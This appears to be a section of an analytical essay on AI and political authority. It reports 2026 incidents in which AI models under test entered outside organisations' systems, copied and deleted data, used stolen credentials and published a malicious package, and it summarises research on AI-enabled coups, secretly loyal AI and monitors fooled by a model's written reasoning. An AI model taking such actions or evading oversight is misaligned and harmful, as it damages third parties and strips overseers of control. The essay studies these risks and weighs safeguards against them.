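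It isn't clear that Diella controls anything. A minister's title gives real authority only if its holder comes up with proposals that officials follow. Even if procurement officials accepted everything Diella produced, the people who write its instructions and choose its data could be the ones deciding who wins a contract. In *Albania's AI Turn*, Hasanaliaj (2026) asks who is in charge when algorithms shape the country's decisions. The question became more pressing when ABC Color reported in *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) that the agency that developed Diella was under investigation for allegedly rigging tenders.

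The government was still promoting Diella that month. Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reports that on 25 September Prime Minister Edi Rama told the UN General Assembly that Albania had created it to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable. He called it an "instrument" of artificial intelligence, a word more suited to a tool that someone else controls than to a minister.

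## AI systems with real control and no authority

In 2026 several AI systems had control without a title, unlike Albania's Diella, which has a minister's title but may not control anything. During tests, they entered the computers of organisations unrelated to the tests, copied data and in one case deleted records. None of them was trying to govern anybody, and the organisations involved treated the intrusions as unauthorised once they knew about them. It is harder to say whether an AI system, or a person who commands many of them, could keep control long enough for people to accept it as authority.

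### What happened in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It describes four incidents in which Claude models being tested for hacking ability entered real organisations' systems. In each test, the model had to find hidden information on a fictional target's machine. It was told there was no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open.

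Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with a name like its fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen real systems ran the package during the hour or so it was available, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026). One belonged to a security company, whose database the model then entered. An internal research model broke into another company's application. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had entered third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

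In July Anthropic considered these events closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because its own instructions had told the models they were in a simulation. In September it called the behaviour misaligned. It found that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that nothing around it was real. But when researchers re-ran it from points in the record with clearer signs that the systems were real, it mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on what the model said. Anthropic found no attempt by the model to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task.

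Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July and notified the affected organisations. The repository's own security system had already removed the package. The first two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions. The January incident was discovered only in August, because Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 test records had left out the set containing it. A second search, of 481 million records, found no other incident as serious.

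A larger intrusion affected Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had accessed some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible. During a test with reduced safeguards, they had left their isolated environment to look for the test's answers. They had also used four accounts on other services.

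In July OpenAI called the incident unprecedented and described the models as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published in August, calls the behaviour misaligned and the incident a "warning shot". It adds that the agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

Hugging Face closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines, revoked the credentials and reported the intrusion to law enforcement, all before it knew whose system was responsible. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research prototype that had done most of the damage, and barred researchers from using it. Agents running another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. This was harder to undo, because a company can take down a dataset but may not be able to recover every copy.

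### Ability, permission and power in the incidents

In August the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident that occurred during its own testing. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, but it then took a series of unauthorised actions. The table classifies this case along with the others.

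| Act | Ability | Permission | Institutional power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 deletes a company's records | Yes | No | None over the company's data |
| Mythos 5 publishes a malicious package | Yes | No | Arguably, because the repository accepts packages from account holders |
| Mythos 5 enters a security company's database | Yes | No | None |
| The research model and the early Opus 4.6 enter outside systems | Yes | No | None |
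| OpenAI's models enter Hugging Face's systems | Yes | No | None |
| Mythos 5 acts on the live internet in the British test | Yes, because the testers provided access | To use the internet, but not for what it did | No sign of any |

Marino and colleagues would call most of these "illegitimate abilities", things an agent can do that none of its powers covers. Publishing the package is the possible exception. Like the shop assistant's forbidden discount, it was against the rules, but the package was still published, and 15 systems ran it.

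Whether the models had permission is less obvious than the table suggests. Anthropic had told them to break into a target and had set no limits on where they could look. But a developer can't give permission to enter someone else's database. Only the owner can, and nobody had asked the owners.

Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because the names matched and it could reach the company from the exercise network. It treated being able to act as evidence of authority, as Voigt did when he pointed to his troops. The error seems to have been partly correctable, since the model went ahead much less often when researchers re-ran it with added clues that the attack was unauthorised.

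The agents that entered Hugging Face relied partly on stolen credentials. A server accepts a valid credential from anyone who presents it, much as the soldiers in Berlin obeyed a man in a captain's uniform. Using credentials also made that part of the intrusion easy to end, because revoking a credential works at once and doesn't require persuading anyone.

### Coups that need fewer people

Nobody at Hugging Face began to take orders from the intruders. A usurper needs people to follow orders, but *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove that need. The paper focuses mainly on people who use AI to seize power, such as heads of state, military officials and the executives of AI companies.

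An AI that seizes power for itself poses a different danger from a general who stages a coup with obedient machines. Others can arrest, bribe or outlive the general, but there may be no such person if the machines act for themselves. The two can also occur in sequence. Forethought points out that plotters might use AI systems that only appear loyal, and these systems could take power from the plotters after the coup.

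In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson told the interviewer Daniel Filan that he expected companies to be able to build secretly loyal AI before AI could successfully hide aims of its own. A company could devote a huge research effort to making a system pass every test, while a system with its own secret aims would have to work out how to pass them by itself. Filan replied that an executive who succeeded should worry that the system was deceiving him too. Davidson agreed that this might make a cautious company hesitate. He put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, similar to his estimate for a takeover by AI itself, but said the number was "very made up".

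Forethought's central argument is that seizures of power have always depended on the cooperation of many people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and clerks can refuse to process a decree or tell a journalist about it. Advanced AI could weaken this check in three ways:

- a leader could replace staff with AI systems that openly obey the leader alone;
- a developer could build systems that seem to serve an institution but are secretly loyal to someone else;
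- a few people could keep the best AI for planning, persuasion, weapons design and hacking to themselves.

A simple formula shows how much replacement could matter. Suppose a coup needs the cooperation of a share q of a government's posts, and AI systems loyal to the plotters hold a share r. The plotters still need q − r of the posts, and people hold only 1 − r of them. The share of people they have to win over is therefore:

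(q − r) / (1 − r)

In the earlier example of a hundred officials, q was 0.6. If machines loyal to the plotters hold half the posts, the plotters need only 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 of the human officials, or one in five.

| Posts held by loyal AI, out of 100 | Posts held by people | People the plotters need | Share of people needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| 20 | 80 | 40 | 50% |
| 40 | 60 | 20 | 33% |
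| 50 | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| 60 | 40 | 0 | 0% |

The share falls slowly at first, then faster. Giving the first ten posts to loyal machines reduces it from 60% to about 56%, while raising the number of machine-held posts from 50 to 60 reduces it from 20% to zero. A country could automate a good part of its government with little apparent change in the risk, and then lose the remaining protection quickly.

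The formula treats all posts as equal, although a tank battalion matters more to a coup than a parks department. It also leaves out expectations. Officials who know that half the posts will certainly cooperate have more reason to expect the coup to succeed, so those the plotters still need should be easier to persuade. And q may be well below 0.6 if most of the other posts don't interfere. Davidson thinks plotters could succeed with 10% of military AI systems if the other 90% were designed to do nothing during a constitutional crisis.

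By the same arithmetic, if AI systems that refuse to join a coup hold a share r of the posts, the plotters need q/(1 − r) of the people. With q at 0.6 and r at 0.5, this is 1.2, so even unanimous support among the people would not be enough. Automation can therefore make a coup much easier or impossible, depending on whom the AI systems obey.

A head of state has an advantage here over the head of a company. A president can argue openly that, as commander-in-chief, he should have military systems that follow his orders, and Davidson thinks current American law might allow this. The president would be using real authority to remove the people who might later refuse orders that exceed it. A company executive would have to plant loyalties secretly, and someone with better tests might discover them years later in a stored copy of the model. The executive would also need to control many different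 military systems, which Davidson thinks may be too difficult.

The report, which Forethought published in April 2025, described capabilities far beyond those of systems at the time. The 2026 intrusions suggest that the hacking part of its argument has become more realistic. They provide much less evidence about loyalty, because no human ordered them and no government had given the models official positions.

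### When the officials are machines

Hart's second condition for a legal system is that its officials accept a common test of what counts as law. If AI systems held most official posts, they might apply that test more consistently than people do. Hart required little of officials' motives, so an AI system that applied the test reliably and objected when other AI systems departed from it would do most of what he expected of an official.

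A bigger difficulty would arise if one developer supplied all the AI officials. Human officials make up their minds separately, as England's judges did in 1649, but whoever controlled the AI officials' training or instructions could change the practice of the entire state at once. The state would still have a rule of recognition, but that person would decide what it was. Green's warning about officials would then apply to that person, who would be the real sovereign.

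Human officials can also wait until a crisis to decide which side to take. Davidson argues that a country that automates its government and army will have decided much of this in advance, perhaps without meaning to. If California tried to leave the United States illegally but with wide public support, the response of the military's AI systems would depend on choices their designers had made years earlier.

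Forethought identifies a danger in each of three ways AI systems could interpret unclear rules. If they follow the intentions of the people who wrote the rules, those people gain far too much power. If they judge for themselves what the text means, somebody may find a loophole. If they defer completely to a court or committee, its members could stage a coup. Human officials don't defer that completely. A supreme court that claimed legislative and executive power without any basis would be unlikely to get the army's support.

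Forethought suggests that the systems might instead predict what the court would decide if its members were acting in good faith, though it admits that this standard is less well defined. In Madagascar, systems that deferred to the High Constitutional Court would have accepted Colonel Randrianirina as head of state on the day it invited him, while systems that predicted what the judges would have decided in good faith might have refused. By refusing, they would have overruled the country's highest constitutional court on the basis of their own prediction. Forethought's firmest recommendation is to look for as many such edge cases as possible beforehand, and to test both the rules and the AI systems against them.

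A usurper with enough AI systems might not need recognition. Regimes seek recognition partly because people who consider a government lawful pay their taxes and go to work without being forced. Forethought argues that strikes and civil disobedience could lose their effect if AI can do the work, and that a ruler could later replace even the people who helped in the coup. Such a ruler's acts could remain void under the old constitution indefinitely, with little practical consequence.

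### Whether AI systems would keep human law

The economist Robin Hanson was more optimistic in his 2009 essay *Prefer Law to Values*. He compared living among machines far more capable than people to retiring in a foreign country. Retirees need their neighbours to respect their property, but not to share their values or want their skills. Hanson thought people could do well among such machines if the machines dealt with people under the same law they used to keep the peace among themselves.

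AI systems could have a selfish reason to keep a legal order that protects people, even if they did not care about people. This reason is strongest if there are many systems with different aims and none can defeat the rest, because they would need contracts, property and some way to settle disputes. If they took everything that people owned, any one of them could be the next to lose its property. It would also be hard to separate human property from theirs if both held shares in the same companies.

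A legal order can exclude one group and still work for everyone else. The Hive blockchain carried on without the accounts its founders left out, and Roman law protected property while allowing slavery. The remaining members need to believe that the exclusion will stop with that group, and a clear line, such as the one between humans and machines, might persuade them.

AI systems might also find other ways to cooperate. According to OpenAI, agents in the Hugging Face incident waited when one of them posted an order to hold, although nobody had authorised it to command the others. Copies of one model may have fewer disputes that need a court. Today's AI systems also own no property for existing law to protect.

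Hanson's argument is a good reason not to let a single AI project dominate. But it gives little reason to expect protection from a human usurper whose machines all obey him, because he can settle disputes among them himself.

### How fast institutions change

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and that its abilities will keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. If so, r in the formula can rise only as fast as ministries and armies buy AI systems, test them, change the relevant laws and let staff go. At each stage, people who still hold their posts can object. A plot that needs loyal machines in half of a government's posts might take many years and be visible for most of that time.

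This is a strong objection to any account in which a coup soon follows a technical breakthrough. Forethought partly agrees, since it expects armies to be cautious, but it also expects military competition, especially war or the threat of war, to hurry them. Some institutions adopt automation quickly even in peacetime, as Australia did with its aged-care tool.

The objection is also weaker if the plotters need only a few posts. An army could automate most of its combat units while the tax office still employed people. And slow adoption does not restrain systems that act from outside an institution. For example, Hugging Face had not adopted the agents that entered its servers. Kapoor and colleagues call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks, and resilience helps against intruders as well as insiders.

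### AI that follows the law

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that AI agents in high-stakes roles, such as government, should be built to obey the people they work for only within the law, and to refuse orders that break important parts of constitutional or criminal law. They propose that the law place duties directly on AI agents, which need not mean giving them the rights of a person.

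Forethought worries about machines replacing the soldiers and clerks who can refuse unlawful orders. Law-following AI addresses this because the machines would refuse such orders in their place. South Korea in December 2024 would have been a fairly easy case. A law-following system could have recognised that President Yoon had a real power to declare martial law and still refused to keep National Assembly members out of their building.

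Filan worries that AI systems could make countries too stable. The United States began with an illegal separation from Britain, and its Constitution then bypassed the Articles of Confederation. Officials who strictly followed the Articles would have had to keep refusing to recognise the new government. Davidson accepts that even a careful version of law-following might lock in too much. Suber's theory allows people to accept a change that the old rules did not authorise, but they could hardly do so if machines ran the courts and kept enforcing those rules.

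O'Keefe and colleagues can reply that a coup is a far more urgent danger than too much stability, and that people can still change the law through lawful amendment. That is reasonable in a democracy with a workable amendment procedure, but much less reassuring under a dictatorship, where the law may forbid every route to change. Law-following systems would also keep obeying a leader who gradually changed the law by lawful means.

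Law-following also depends on getting the facts right. A system that convinces itself it is in a simulation can conclude that nobody's rights are at stake. Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident as a test that could not be solved within the permitted area. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated. This shows that a belief about the facts can remove a restraint without changing the rule behind it. It does not establish that the newer models would do the same to a real company, because they were correct about the simulation.

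### What it still achieves to call an act void

If an AI system or its owner takes control without authority, the old institution's rules still give people a reason to refuse the new controller's orders. Hugging Face didn't need a court ruling to shut the agents out. An official who knows that a decree is void can ignore it and can expect some colleagues to independently conclude the same. But people can refuse only if they know what has happened. The companies that Claude entered couldn't object while they were unaware of it.

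The lack of authority is also a ground for reversing what the intruder did. A court can order the return of property, and an administrator can restore a deleted record from a backup. If a program transferred a company's shares without authority, the company could correct its register and treat the earlier owners as having owned the shares throughout.

Holding someone liable can also help. The court in Berlin punished Voigt for acts that never had the effect he announced. An AI system can't serve a prison sentence, so liability has to fall on the people or companies that built it, ran it or ordered it to act. This may be straightforward when a developer identifies its own model, as OpenAI did. If nobody comes forward, the victims first have to find out whose system it was.

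None of this helps with irreversible effects. A court can declare a detention order void, but it can't give the prisoner back the lost years. Nor can it make private data secret again after strangers have copied it, or bring back people whom an automated army has killed.

Time can make even reversible effects difficult to undo. Suppose an AI system without authority ran a land registry for three years, and thousands of families bought homes through it. The de facto officer doctrine might not apply, because courts developed it for people who appeared to have been appointed. But judges would probably look for another way to protect the buyers, as they did for people who had relied on the ordinary laws of secessionist Texas or on Manitoba's invalid statutes. Much of the system's work would then stand, although the system would gain no authority.

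In the worst case, r reaches q in the formula, so the plotters need no people and nobody is left to refuse. Judges could still declare the new ruler's decrees void, and citizens could agree. But court officers, police and soldiers have to carry out a judgment, and by then they might all be machines that obey the ruler. Chief Justice Beadle's point that a court depends on whoever enforces its orders would then apply much more strongly.

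### How well the proposed safeguards would work

Forethought recommends many safeguards, and they protect different things. The table compares some of the main ones.

| Safeguard | What it mainly protects | When it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems refuse unlawful orders | The ability to refuse | The law is unclear, or the system misjudges the facts |
| Several officials must approve large military operations | The ability to refuse | One leader appoints all of them |
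| Armies buy AI from several independent suppliers | The ability to refuse | The suppliers all rely on one developer's models |
| Autonomous weapons have a separate off-switch | Reversal | The damage is already done, or the plotters control the switch |
| Independent auditors look for hidden loyalties | Early detection | The auditors lack access, or their own AI is much weaker |
| Companies log how people use powerful AI, and others review the logs | Detection and liability | The reviewers work for the plotters |

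The formula gives a rough idea of how much independent suppliers could help. Suppose AI holds half of all posts and four suppliers provide equal shares of it. If one supplier's systems are secretly loyal to the plotters and the other three suppliers' systems refuse to take part, the plotters control 12.5% of all posts. They still need another 47.5%, which is 95% of the posts that people hold. If all four suppliers had used models from one disloyal developer, the plotters would need only 20% of the posts that people hold. Forethought also recommends independent suppliers, though without these numbers, and stresses that different AI projects must help to design the systems as well as sell them.

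Evidence from the 2026 incidents supports some of these proposals and raises doubts about others. Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught its own models. New monitors reliably blocked attempts to leave a test environment. Another monitor, which reviews records afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated. This put it in much the same position as the treasurer of Köpenick, who accepted an intruder's own explanation. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half.

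Off-switches and revocable credentials are useful because they change what a system can do, not only what it is allowed to do. But whoever controls such a mechanism can also remove it, as Justin Sun's side did when it took over Steem. A president who has already replaced the people responsible for an off-switch may face no more resistance than Sun did.

Forethought acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of its safeguards, but replies that some, such as conditions in a contract between a government and an AI company, can't be changed without the other side's agreement. It also thinks many potential usurpers would act only if an opportunity arose, so even removable safeguards could prevent some attempts. Both replies are reasonable while other people can still resist, but they weaken as r rises. This is a reason to put the safeguards in place before governments automate their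 armies and police.

Forethought tentatively suggests that governments could forbid autonomous weapons from firing on their own citizens and leave any human insurrection to human soldiers. If an army kept that rule, a president who wanted to clear a parliament would still need people to do it, and they could refuse. However, human soldiers may die doing work that machines could have done, and a government might be tempted to suspend the rule in an emergency. The rule would also need to cover general-purpose robots that someone could quickly turn into weapons, because a coup does not require purpose-built weapons.
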